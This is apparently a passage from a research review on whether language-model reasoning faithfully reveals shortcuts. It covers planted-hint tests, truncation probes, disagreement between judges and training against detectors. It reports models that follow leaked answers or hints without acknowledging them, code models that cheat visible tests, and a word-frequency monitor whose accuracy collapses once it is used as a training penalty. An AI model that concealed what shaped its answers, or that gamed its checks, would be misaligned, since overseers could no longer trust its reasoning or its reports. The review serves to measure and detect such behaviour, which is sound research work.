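That threshold is close to the similarity between the final queries and queries written with hardly any reasoning. When Datta and colleagues stopped Qwen3-4B's reasoning at random points, saving 91% of its reasoning tokens, its queries still had an average similarity of 0.902 to the final ones. A slightly stricter or looser threshold could therefore change the share of "unchanged" queries considerably.

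Their method also compares each query with the next one, which can hide gradual change. If the first and second queries have a similarity of 0.9, and so do the second and third, the similarity between the first and third can be as low as

2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62.

Every comparison would pass even though the query had changed substantially. A self-commitment curve avoids this problem by comparing each forced answer with the final one. Neither approach shows whether two differently worded queries would retrieve the same documents, which is what matters to the user.

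These tests involved a single call. An agent may make dozens, and each result can change what the agent should do next. Its final answer may depend on information that did not exist when it began reasoning, so a curve for the whole task would mostly show when the information arrived. Testing each decision separately would make more sense.

### Open-ended answers

When the answer is an essay, a diagnosis with reasons or a piece of advice, both probes would have to rely on a judge, so neither has a well-defined reference. Shen, Shang and colleagues, whose verifier checked for a matching integer, say that open-ended tutoring would require richer verifiers. The closest these studies have come to measuring open-ended answers is the search queries, which are only a few words long.

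A model can also keep reasoning while it writes a long answer. If its reasoning is cut short and it has to write a 500-word reply, it can work out its position in the opening paragraphs, just as the DeepSeek model finished its maths in the answer section. A good reply after an early cut would therefore show that the model didn't need the reasoning that was cut, but not that it had already decided what to say.

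A tester could instead require the answer to include one specific decision, such as whether to recommend surgery. That would bring back a short answer that is easy to compare, and also the guessing floor, which is 50% for a yes-or-no decision. It would not test the reasons for the recommendation, which may be what the reader of an open-ended answer most needs to trust.

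## How can anyone check that a flagged model really used the hint?

A flag shows only that the answer was available early, which can happen without a hint. To show that the model used a hint, an auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on timing.

Shen and colleagues labelled runs by whether the prompt contained a hint, which doesn't show that the model used it. A counterfactual hint test can show this. For example, Wang and colleagues labelled their hacks by swapping a correct hint for a wrong one.

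### Swapping a correct hint for a wrong one

The correct answer to the problem about Beth's cookies is 6. Suppose a tester runs the problem without a hint, with a hint of 6, and with a hint of 7. The table gives hypothetical answers for four kinds of model.

| How the model reaches its answer | No hint | Hint of 6 | Hint of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't solve the problem and copies the hint | 8 | 6 | 7 |
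| Can solve the problem but copies the hint anyway | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Solves the problem and uses the hint to check the result | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Solves the problem and ignores the hint | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If changing only the hint from 6 to 7 also changes the model's answer from 6 to 7, the answer depends on the hint. A single change could still be chance, so the tester should repeat each run. Deleting the hint would miss a model that can solve the problem but copies the hint anyway.

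Neither test distinguishes a model that checks its result against the hint from one that ignores the hint. A model that checks might reach 6, see that the hint agrees and stop. Given a hint of 7, it might notice the conflict, redo the division and keep 6. The hint changes how much the model writes and perhaps how confident it is, but not its final answer, so the test detects no effect.

The swap can also miss real copying, because a model that copied the correct hint may still reject a wrong one that looks implausible.

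### The planted-hint test

The swap tests whether an answer depends on a hint. The planted-hint test also checks whether the written reasoning discloses that dependence.

The tester asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer. They then repeat the question with a hint that points to a different option, and keep the response only if the model switches to that option. A judge reads the CoT of each kept response and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The acknowledgement rate is the share of kept responses whose CoT acknowledges the hint.

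This check requires a known hint and a judge. It doesn't need a verifier, because the tester only compares the model's two answers with each other and with the hint. The tester needs an answer key only to separate correct hints from incorrect ones.

The method comes from Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, who showed that cues such as a suggested answer could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, extended it to reasoning models with six kinds of hint:

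- a user or expert suggests an answer
- the model appears to have given that answer earlier
- a black square marks the right option in a series of examples, and then marks an option in the real question
- metadata in the prompt includes an answer key
- the prompt contains code from the grader that reveals the expected answer
- a message claims that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer

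Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had followed about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Acknowledgment rates can be lower for subtle cues. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, acknowledged the black squares 3% of the time, and three reasoning models did so 17% to 35% of the time.

Some switches happen by chance, and Chen and colleagues correct for this. Suppose 100 four-option questions get a hint, 20 answers move to the hinted option, and 2 move to each of the two remaining options. About 2 of the 20 switches would probably have happened without the hint. The correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options, which is doubtful when the hinted option is also correct.

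### Thirty models in August 2026

By late 2025, Anthropic's system cards for several Claude models had reported that recent models rarely used the hints, which left the company without a good measure of faithfulness. A replication from August 2026 found that this was too strong, because all thirty models it tested still followed some incorrect hints. It ran all six hints on ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight reasoning models, using questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond.

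The kind of hint mattered a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user's wrong suggestion, but it followed the black squares on 24% of the eligible questions with an incorrect hint. Leaked grader code swayed it far more than any other incorrect hint.

Models followed correct hints more often than incorrect ones but were less likely to acknowledge the correct ones. The median gap in acknowledgement across the thirty models was about 34 percentage points.

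Part of that gap comes from the test's design. A question counts only if the model's first answer differs from the hint, so a correct hint is tested only on questions the model got wrong. On a second try without any hint, Sonnet 4.5 got such questions right about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. The test would record such corrections as switches and, when the CoT didn't mention the hint, as unfaithful, even if the model had solved the problem itself.

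To check this, the replication asked each of these questions five times without a hint and dropped the 41% or so that the model got right at least once. The median gap fell to 19 points, but all thirty models still showed one. The filter probably missed a few lucky answers, since a model that solves a question 10% of the time will fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

The judge had to find both that the CoT mentioned the hint and that the answer relied on it. Reliance is harder to see when the hint is correct, because sound reasoning leads to the same answer. Counting mentions alone still left a gap of about 21 points.

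A likely reason is that a wrong hint, unlike a correct one, tends to conflict with the model's own working, and the model has to address the conflict somewhere in its text. Young (discussed below) cites an extreme case from Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 was given 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

This matters for truncation probes because they are mostly used to find leaked answers that are correct. Acknowledgement rates measured with incorrect hints will probably overstate how often a model acknowledges using such an answer. Reading the text is least reliable when the leaked answer is correct, so a probe that doesn't depend on acknowledgement is most useful in that case.

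The correct-hint results are noisy because few questions qualified, only 14 to 63 per model on MMLU (238 for Sonnet 4.5, which ran on a larger set) and 11 to 83 on GPQA-Diamond. Differences between models on correct hints therefore mean little, though the direction of the gap was the same every time.

The author also gives two wider caveats. First, a human designed nearly all of the experiments, but an automated AI research system ran them and made mistakes, including a judge prompt biased towards "unfaithful" in unclear cases. The author corrected the errors that came to light and was about 85% confident that all the basic conclusions were right. Second, the judge saw only summaries of the newest closed models' reasoning. These summaries may leave out a mention of the hint, so these models' rates aren't comparable with those from raw reasoning. Comparing correct and incorrect hints within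 one model is safer, as long as both kinds of hint are summarized in the same way.

### Hints on maths problems

Most planted-hint tests use multiple-choice questions, while most truncation studies use maths problems with free answers. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) helps connect the two by planting hints in maths problems. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models, on 100 problems from each of three maths datasets and one logic dataset. The hint was attributed to a professor or appeared in a line labelled "restricted data", and it gave the answer directly or as a calculation with two or four operations.

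These are some of the acknowledgement rates, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. GSM-Hard is a more difficult relative of GSM8K.

| Model and dataset | Hint | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, GSM-Hard | Professor, answer | 10.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini, GSM-Hard | Restricted data, answer | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| Gemini, GSM-Hard | Professor, two-step calculation | 92.0% | 88.5% |
| Gemini, MATH-500 | Professor, answer | 2.2% | 48.1% |
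| GPT-4o, GSM-Hard | Professor, answer | 0% | 0% |

When hints stated the answer directly, Gemini acknowledged incorrect hints much more often than correct ones, as in the larger replication. The gap disappeared when the hint was a calculation, probably because the model had to work it out in the text. GPT-4o rarely acknowledged hints that directly stated an answer to the maths problems, whether the answer was right or wrong.

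These rates cover every response in a valid format, including those where the hint changed nothing, so a low rate doesn't by itself show that a model hid anything. The accuracy figures can fill that gap. On AIME problems, GPT-4o was correct 17.5% of the time without a hint and 70.8% of the time when the prompt leaked the answer as restricted data. At least 53 responses in every 100 therefore owed their correct answer to the leak, but only about 3 in 100 acknowledged it. Even if all of those 3 were among the 53, around half of all responses used the leak without admitting it. (This calculation is not in the paper, and it ignores the few responses in an invalid format.)

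This result doesn't rely on a judge's view of what influenced the answer, but it applies only to the group and doesn't show which correct responses used the leak.

### The verdict depends on the judge

In the August 2026 replication, DeepSeek-R1 followed incorrect hints much less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and its reasoning acknowledged them much more often. The replication ran a sample of the questions through a second hosting company and got similar results, so the host was probably not the cause. The lower rate of following hints remains unexplained.

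Part of the difference in acknowledgement comes from which model was the judge. On the same transcripts, Claude 3 Opus gave a much lower figure for acknowledgement than the newer Claude Opus 4.8, and the lower figure was close to the one from 2025.

One transcript shows how two judges can disagree. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what to do about an 87-year-old patient who was refusing insulin, and leaked grader code in the prompt pointed to seeking a legal guardian. The raw reasoning returned several times to what the code expected, but it kept favouring the option to respect her refusal and ended by choosing it. The model then answered that a guardian was needed. Opus 4.8 judged that the reasoning had acknowledged its reliance on the code. Claude 3 Opus judged that it hadn't, because the reasoning argued against using the code. If answers forced partway through the reasoning had followed the written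 argument, the model would have appeared to commit late, and a truncation probe would have missed a clear case of hint use.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open-weight reasoning models with incorrect hints only. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, excluding a sixth hint that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether they acknowledged the hint, and the rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the 2025 figure, though Young's hints were more explicit and the hosted model may have changed.

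A judge who sees only the final reply would badly underestimate how often these models acknowledge a hint. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only about 28.6% of their final replies. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero.

A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three detectors to the same 10,276 responses. Keyword patterns gave an overall rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models for the cases the patterns missed raised the rate to 82.6%. The third detector, Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%.

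Some disagreements were larger than these averages suggest. When an expert had suggested the answer, the panel method found acknowledgement in 97.3% of responses and Sonnet 4 in 53.9%. Sonnet 4 rejected 883 responses that the panel method had accepted, and accepted only 2 that the panel method had rejected. The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the twelve models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel method and seventh with Sonnet 4.

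Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and concludes that B is right. A keyword search counts this as acknowledgement. A stricter judge may decide that the text gives the analysis, not the professor, as the reason for the answer. But the hint changed the answer in all these cases, so the analysis probably wasn't as independent as it looks. Young had no human labels and doesn't claim that any of the detectors is correct.

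A keyword search has another problem when the hint is correct, because any successful derivation will contain the hinted value. The detector in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore restricts its search to cases where the hint is wrong, and looks there for phrases that attribute the value to the prompt.

High agreement with human labels can also be misleading. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a judge that agreed with their own labels 80% of the time but had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. If all three figures come from the same sample, only about 16% of the responses really acknowledged the hint, and a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the labels about 84% of the time.

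### What an unmentioned hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava object to the test itself. A model's computation is spread over many components at once, and a CoT has to compress it into a short linear text. Leaving out one influence may make the account incomplete without making the rest of it false. They would reserve "unfaithful" for text that doesn't match the computation behind the answer.

They tested this on three small models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. The planted-hint test labeled at least 80% of the CoTs unfaithful in every setting. They then applied two other tests to those CoTs. One replaced the whole CoT with an ellipsis and checked whether the answer changed. The other trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer without a CoT changed. A change in either test counts as evidence of faithfulness, because it suggests that the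 reasoning affected the answer.

The ellipsis changed more than 20% of answers in many settings, and 60% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers with the black squares. In the cases where the forgetting test could be run, at least half of that model's CoTs contained a step that mattered. Because the judge was weak, Zaman and Srivastava repeated both tests on CoTs that contained no words from the hint, and their findings held.

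The ellipsis test is almost the same as the first point on a hint-visible commitment curve. It leaves the hint in the prompt, removes the reasoning and compares the new answer with the original. The results therefore indicate how a truncation probe would behave in cases where the hint demonstrably changed the answer but the CoT omits this. If the ellipsis changes the answer, the model had not committed to its original answer before it started reasoning, and a probe at that point would miss the hint use.

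How often this happens depends on the hint. For two larger models, the ellipsis changed up to 72% of answers with the black squares, but almost none with the answer key in the metadata, except for Qwen3-32B on one dataset. Truncation probes should therefore be good at detecting a hint that states the answer and much worse at detecting one the model has to interpret. Zaman and Srivastava didn't measure a full curve, so it could still rise after the first few sentences.

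### More samples and faithful@k

If a model leaves the hint out only for brevity, another attempt might include it. Zaman and Srivastava measure this with faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled CoTs acknowledges the hint. For a question with n samples that switched to the hinted answer, c of which acknowledge the hint, it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The final score is the average over all questions.

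Suppose 40 samples switch and 4 of them acknowledge the hint. The score is 0.10 for k = 1 and 0.88 for k = 16.

Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 with the professor's hint, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made little difference for any of the three models with the black squares or the metadata. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor's hint is really incompleteness. They argue that the steady rise is hard to explain if models are only faithful at random.

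That argument is weak because the score rises with k whenever some samples acknowledge the hint and others don't, whatever the reason. If each sample had an independent 10% chance of acknowledging the hint, the score would be 0.81 at k = 16. With a 0.5% chance, it would be only 0.08, and the curve would look nearly flat. Different base rates could therefore produce both patterns.

The measure shows that a model can acknowledge a hint. But knowing that another attempt would have mentioned the hint doesn't help an auditor who needs to assess one flagged response.

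Their stronger evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the CoT. The baseline is the probability of the hinted option when the prompt has no hint and the CoT is the one the model wrote without it. The direct effect is the rise in this probability when the tester adds the hint to the prompt but keeps that CoT. The indirect effect is the rise when the tester leaves the hint out but substitutes the CoT the model wrote with it. For example, if the baseline is 0.10 and these two changes raise the probability to 0.35 and 0.45, the direct effect is 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.35.

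The indirect effect is close to what a masked replay measures. With the professor's hint, it was clearly above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the CoTs did not acknowledge the hint. This agrees with what Macar and colleagues found when they moved such CoTs to a prompt without the hint. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares, which fits the ellipsis results.

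Zaman and Srivastava are right that an unmentioned hint doesn't make a CoT irrelevant to the answer. But a CoT can pass a hint's influence on to the answer and still mislead its reader. If a model recommends an option because of a professor's remark and writes only about chemistry, the chemistry may have helped produce the answer, but the reader can't see why the argument favored that option. For someone who relies on the text to detect shortcuts, this omission is as serious as a false explanation.

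### What each method can certify about one trace

All of these methods have limits when the question is whether one particular response used a hint.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation probe with the hint visible | The answer was available early from the prompt and text together | Whether it came from the hint |
| New response with a wrong hint | The model can follow such a hint on this problem | Whether it did so in the original response |
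| Many responses with and without the hint | A minimum probability that an answer depended on the hint | Copying on problems the model can also solve |
| Same text with the hint changed or removed | Whether the answer still depends on the prompt's hint once the text is in place | Whether the hint shaped the text |
| Judge | Whether the text appears to acknowledge the hint | Whether the hint had any effect |

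The most direct check is to sample the model repeatedly with and without the hint. If it answers 6 in 10% of runs without the hint and 95% of runs with it, then at least (95 − 10)/95, or 89%, of the hinted answers of 6 depended on the hint. If nothing else distinguishes the flagged response from the other hinted answers of 6, there is also at least an 89% probability that its answer depended on the hint. Bürger and colleagues used this calculation for medical diagnoses. It requires enough runs to estimate both rates.

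The bound is much less useful for a capable model. If the model answers 6 in 95% of runs without the hint and 100% with it, the minimum falls to 5%, though the model could have copied the hint every time. An auditor could try a wrong hint, such as 7. If the model answers 7 in most of those runs, it usually copies hints on this problem, and the flagged response was probably copied too. If it keeps answering 6, the auditor still can't rule out copying, because the model may trust a hint only when the hint matches its own result.

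## Do the probes still work once models are trained against them?

The experiments so far use probes to examine a finished model or to monitor its training without influencing it. A developer who can detect shortcuts will also want to train the model not to use them, and the obvious way is to reduce the reward for any response a probe flags. But this could lower the probe's score without changing the behaviour the score is supposed to measure.

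Wang and colleagues considered penalising high TRACE scores during training, but they expected the model to learn to hack with low scores instead and left the experiment to future work.

In May 2026, Parekh and Goyal trained models using a probe based on forced answers. Their method, ProFIL (probe-filtered reinforcement learning), targets the redundant reasoning that models write on ordinary prompts. Their experiments included no hints or planted loopholes.

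### Turning forced answers into a filter

ProFIL starts with responses from the base model. Parekh and Goyal force an answer after every step and use a verifier to find the first step where the answer is correct. They call this the commitment point and treat every later step as "theater". If a response has T steps and the commitment point is step c, the redundant share is (T − c)/(T − 1).

Suppose a model solves the problem about Beth's cookies in three lines, then writes five lines of rechecking. If it can already give the answer, 6, after the second line, the redundant share is (8 − 2)/(8 − 1), or about 0.86. This counts both the rechecking and the third line, which contains the final division, as redundant.

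The label also relies on the verifier's confirmation that 6 is correct, which the model doesn't have when it rechecks its work. On another problem, the same rechecking might catch a mistake. Corrections made before the first correct answer aren't labeled redundant. In one GSM8K problem, a model first gave 1,200 feet, then subtracted a dragon's reach of 1,000 feet to get 200. Only its later restatement counted as redundant.

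Parekh and Goyal then use the labels to train a small classifier on the base model's activations at two layers. It estimates the probability that each step comes after the commitment point. Its AUROC on held-out responses ranged from 0.924 to 0.991 across four domains. The trained classifier can score new responses without a verifier, but it inherits the verifier's errors through the labels.

During reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes eight responses to each prompt. A frozen copy of the base model processes the same text, and the classifier takes the copy's activations as input. If the classifier's average probability across a response reaches a threshold, the response gets no reward and no weight of its own in the update. The threshold is 0.2 for programming and 0.5 elsewhere.

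The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the eight responses in a group are correct and the filter removes two of these. Without the filter, each correct response would have a weight of 1 and each wrong one −1. With the filter, the two remaining correct responses each have a weight of 1.73, the two removed ones have 0, and the four wrong ones, if they all pass the filter, have −0.58. Training therefore favours correct responses with low scores but doesn't directly discourage those with high scores.

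The classifier reads only the frozen copy, so the trained model can change its score only by changing what it writes. But the frozen copy does not learn any loophole the trained model learns during training, so the classifier can detect the loophole only through its effects on the text.

### Results in four domains

Parekh and Goyal used an 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems) and a 7-billion-parameter model for tool use and MMLU-Redux. They compared each model with one trained the same way but without the filter. In the table, the flagged share is the share of responses that the classifier scored at 0.9 or above. For tool use, it is the average share of a response's planning blocks that scored that high.

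| Domain | Test cases | Flagged share, no filter | Flagged share, ProFIL | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, ProFIL | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 77.8% | 83.0% | −19% |
| LiveCodeBench | 131 | 0.267 | 0.076 | 21.4% | 18.3% | −4% |
| ToolUse | 68 | 0.527 | 0.468 | 52.9% | 55.9% | −18% |
| MMLU-Redux | 500 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 62.4% | 62.4% | +5% |

Parekh and Goyal describe these results as reductions of 11% to 100%, but the 100% reduction is on GSM8K, where flagged responses fell only from three to none. On MMLU-Redux, they fell from eight to four. The confidence intervals overlap on both benchmarks and in tool use. Only LiveCodeBench shows a clear change, from 35 flagged responses to 10.

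The size of that change depends on the cut-off, which was 0.9. At a cut-off of 0.5, the flagged share on LiveCodeBench fell 60%, from 0.328 to 0.130. At 0.05, it fell only 17%, from 0.489 to 0.405.

The number of LiveCodeBench problems solved fell from 28 to 24 when the final models gave their most likely answers. Parekh and Goyal's main results instead use the best validation score during training, which rose from 30% to 37%. They acknowledge that the conclusion about accuracy depends on the measure used. Each condition had only one training run, so either difference could be due to chance.

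To test whether ProFIL merely rewards brevity, the ProFIL paper trained another LiveCodeBench model with a small penalty for every character. At the unfiltered model's average length, the penalty was about 0.31, against a reward of 1 for a correct program. This model wrote the shortest reasoning of the three, but its flagged share was 0.374, compared with 0.267 for the unfiltered model and 0.076 for ProFIL. The intervals for the length-penalized and unfiltered models overlap. Shortening the reasoning was evidently not enough to lower the flagged share.

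### Did the reasoning change or only the score?

The share of flagged responses comes from the same classifier that filtered the training data, so it can't show whether the reasoning improved. Parekh and Goyal therefore had GPT-4.1 grade 100 LiveCodeBench responses from each model, using a written description of faithful reasoning and without access to the classifier's scores. GPT-4.1 rated 49% of the unfiltered model's responses faithful and 73% of ProFIL's.

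A second judge compared pairs of responses and chose the one with more padding for its length. It chose the unfiltered model's response in 71% of pairs on GSM8K, 72% on tool use, 58% on MMLU-Redux and 57% on LiveCodeBench. These results are hard to reconcile with the classifier's, which showed the clearest improvement on LiveCodeBench and almost nothing to improve on GSM8K. If the judge compared one pair for each of the 131 LiveCodeBench problems, 57% would not be clearly above chance.

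Some of the change is visible in the text. On LiveCodeBench, the unfiltered model often restarted a finished derivation under a heading such as "Approach" or "Solution". It did this in 31 of 43 high-scoring responses and 2 of 72 low-scoring ones, while none of ProFIL's 131 responses contained such a block. The difference between high- and low-scoring responses suggests that the classifier may partly have been recognising this format.

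Parekh and Goyal also audited the classifier. They forced new answers on LiveCodeBench responses from the trained models, labelled them with the verifier, and checked whether the original classifier could still separate redundant reasoning from the rest. Its AUROC was 1.000 before, during and after training. This is good evidence that, on this benchmark, training did not produce redundant responses that the classifier ranked among the non-redundant ones.

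But AUROC measures only ranking. If the scores of all redundant responses fell from 0.95 to 0.60 while those of clean ones stayed at 0.10, the AUROC would still be 1.000, though no redundant response would reach the 0.9 cut-off. Such a shift is less likely because a new classifier trained on the updated model flagged similar shares of responses to the original classifier, 0.290 without the filter and 0.069 with it.

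The audit covers only LiveCodeBench, where few redundant responses may have remained after training, so the final AUROC could be based on few cases. The audit also treats the forced-answer labels as correct. A response in which no prefix gives the correct answer counts as having no redundant steps, even if the model was repeating itself, so a model that solves fewer problems can look less redundant. Parekh and Goyal found that this did not explain the improvement on GSM8K and MMLU-Redux, but there was little improvement in those domains.

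The comparison with steering the model's activations adds little, because the flagged share was already 0.080 without steering, close to ProFIL's 0.076. With steering, it was 0.090 to 0.100.

### Filtering the training data once

A developer can also use a probe only once, to choose examples for further training. This trains the model against the probe's score less than using the probe throughout reinforcement learning does. Wang, Pham and colleagues tested TRACE and their own gradient-based detector, GRIFT, this way.

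They trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths and code prompts with leaked answers and stopped before hacking became dominant. They then sampled responses to the training problems, kept those with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on the ones a detector rated least likely to be hacks. For comparison, they also selected correct responses at random.

For maths and code, the table gives the share of problems the model answered correctly whether the hint was right or wrong. AR-LSAT had no hints, so its column gives ordinary test accuracy.

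| Model | Maths | Code | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | Not applicable |
| Trained with the loophole throughout | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

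TRACE's selection beat a random one by two to three percentage points on maths and AR-LSAT. On code, it left the model worse than before fine-tuning. Accuracy on prompts with the leaked solution also rose from 49.5% to 67.2%, which suggests that the model relied more on the leak. GRIFT did better on all three tasks and lowered accuracy on the leaked prompts to 32.8%.

The quality of the selected data probably explains some of the difference. In maths, 88% of the responses GRIFT selected passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for TRACE. Even so, GRIFT recovered only part of the performance lost to the loophole. These results show that an imperfect detector can improve a dataset, but not whether it would stay accurate if the model kept training against it.

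### Rewarding the model for needing its reasoning

ProFIL and TRACE both depend on a verifier at some stage, but Yu and colleagues tried a training signal that doesn't need one. Their Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) score is near zero when the CoT hardly affects the answer, so rewarding a high CIR discourages the model from committing to an answer early.

They paired CIR with Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). To calculate SR, they deleted the final answer from the CoT and gave the remaining text to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if both attempts produce the same answer and 0 otherwise. A high average suggests that the text is complete enough to follow without the question.

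Rewarding only correct answers lowered SR on 17 of the 40 tasks and CIR on slightly more. Training to reason beat training to answer directly by an average of 18 percentage points on tasks where at least one measure finished high, but did about 5 points worse where both finished below 0.15.

The opposite can happen on harder problems. On the hardest level of MATH, ordinary training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

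Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise the scores where ordinary training did not. One was to fine-tune the model on a few worked examples before reinforcement learning. They tested this on eight tasks where CIR and SR were near zero. The examples contained o3-mini's reasoning but not its final answers. With 64 examples, CIR finished at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Final accuracy also improved.

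The other was to add CIR to the reward:

total reward = task reward + β × CIR.

To save compute, CIR was calculated at ten points in the CoT instead of at every token. With β = 1, both CIR and SR rose above their levels under ordinary training, while accuracy stayed about the same. Three more runs with β = 0.8 also ended with similar accuracy.

The rise in SR is more informative than the CIR result, because CIR was part of the reward and SR came from a different model reading the text. In a separate check, a language model found more concrete steps and explicit calculations but less varied wording. But none of these tests included a hint or loophole, so they don't show whether a low CIR would still identify a shortcut after this training.

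Combining the two aims may not always be so easy. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) used a different faithfulness reward with Qwen3-14B. When this was added to a reward for correct answers, the correctness reward stopped improving. The study reserved hint use and a truncation score for evaluation. Training on FOLIO, a logic dataset, raised accuracy without improving either measure.

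### Penalising early commitment directly

Zhou and Tao's experiment is still the closest test of a self-commitment score under training. After they trained models to avoid high scores, low scores were no longer trustworthy.

Shen and colleagues did not train a model against their probe, and nobody appears to have trained one against commitment latency itself. Zhang and colleagues added their entropy-based commitment score to the scores of reward models, which rank responses for training, and report that this made the rankings 8.28% more faithful. That result doesn't show how a model would change if it were trained on those rankings.

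Experiments with other detectors suggest that the result of training against a detector depends on the detector and the strength of the penalty. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a penalty weight times a detector's score. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing programs were cheats. With their activation-based detector and a penalty weight of 2 or 10, that share fell to between 1% and 5% after 120 training steps, and the detector remained accurate.

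With a penalty weight of 0.5, the share of cheats was 81%, about the same as without a penalty. The penalty could fail even when the detector worked, because a hack with the highest possible detector score still received a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while an honest failure received nothing.

A detector based on word frequencies failed in a different way. With a penalty weight of 10, its AUROC on the model's passing programs fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, so it usually ranked cheats as less suspicious than honest programs. Cheating returned to 46% of passing programs during training. The activation-based detector, which was not used in that training run, still flagged 96% of the cheats.
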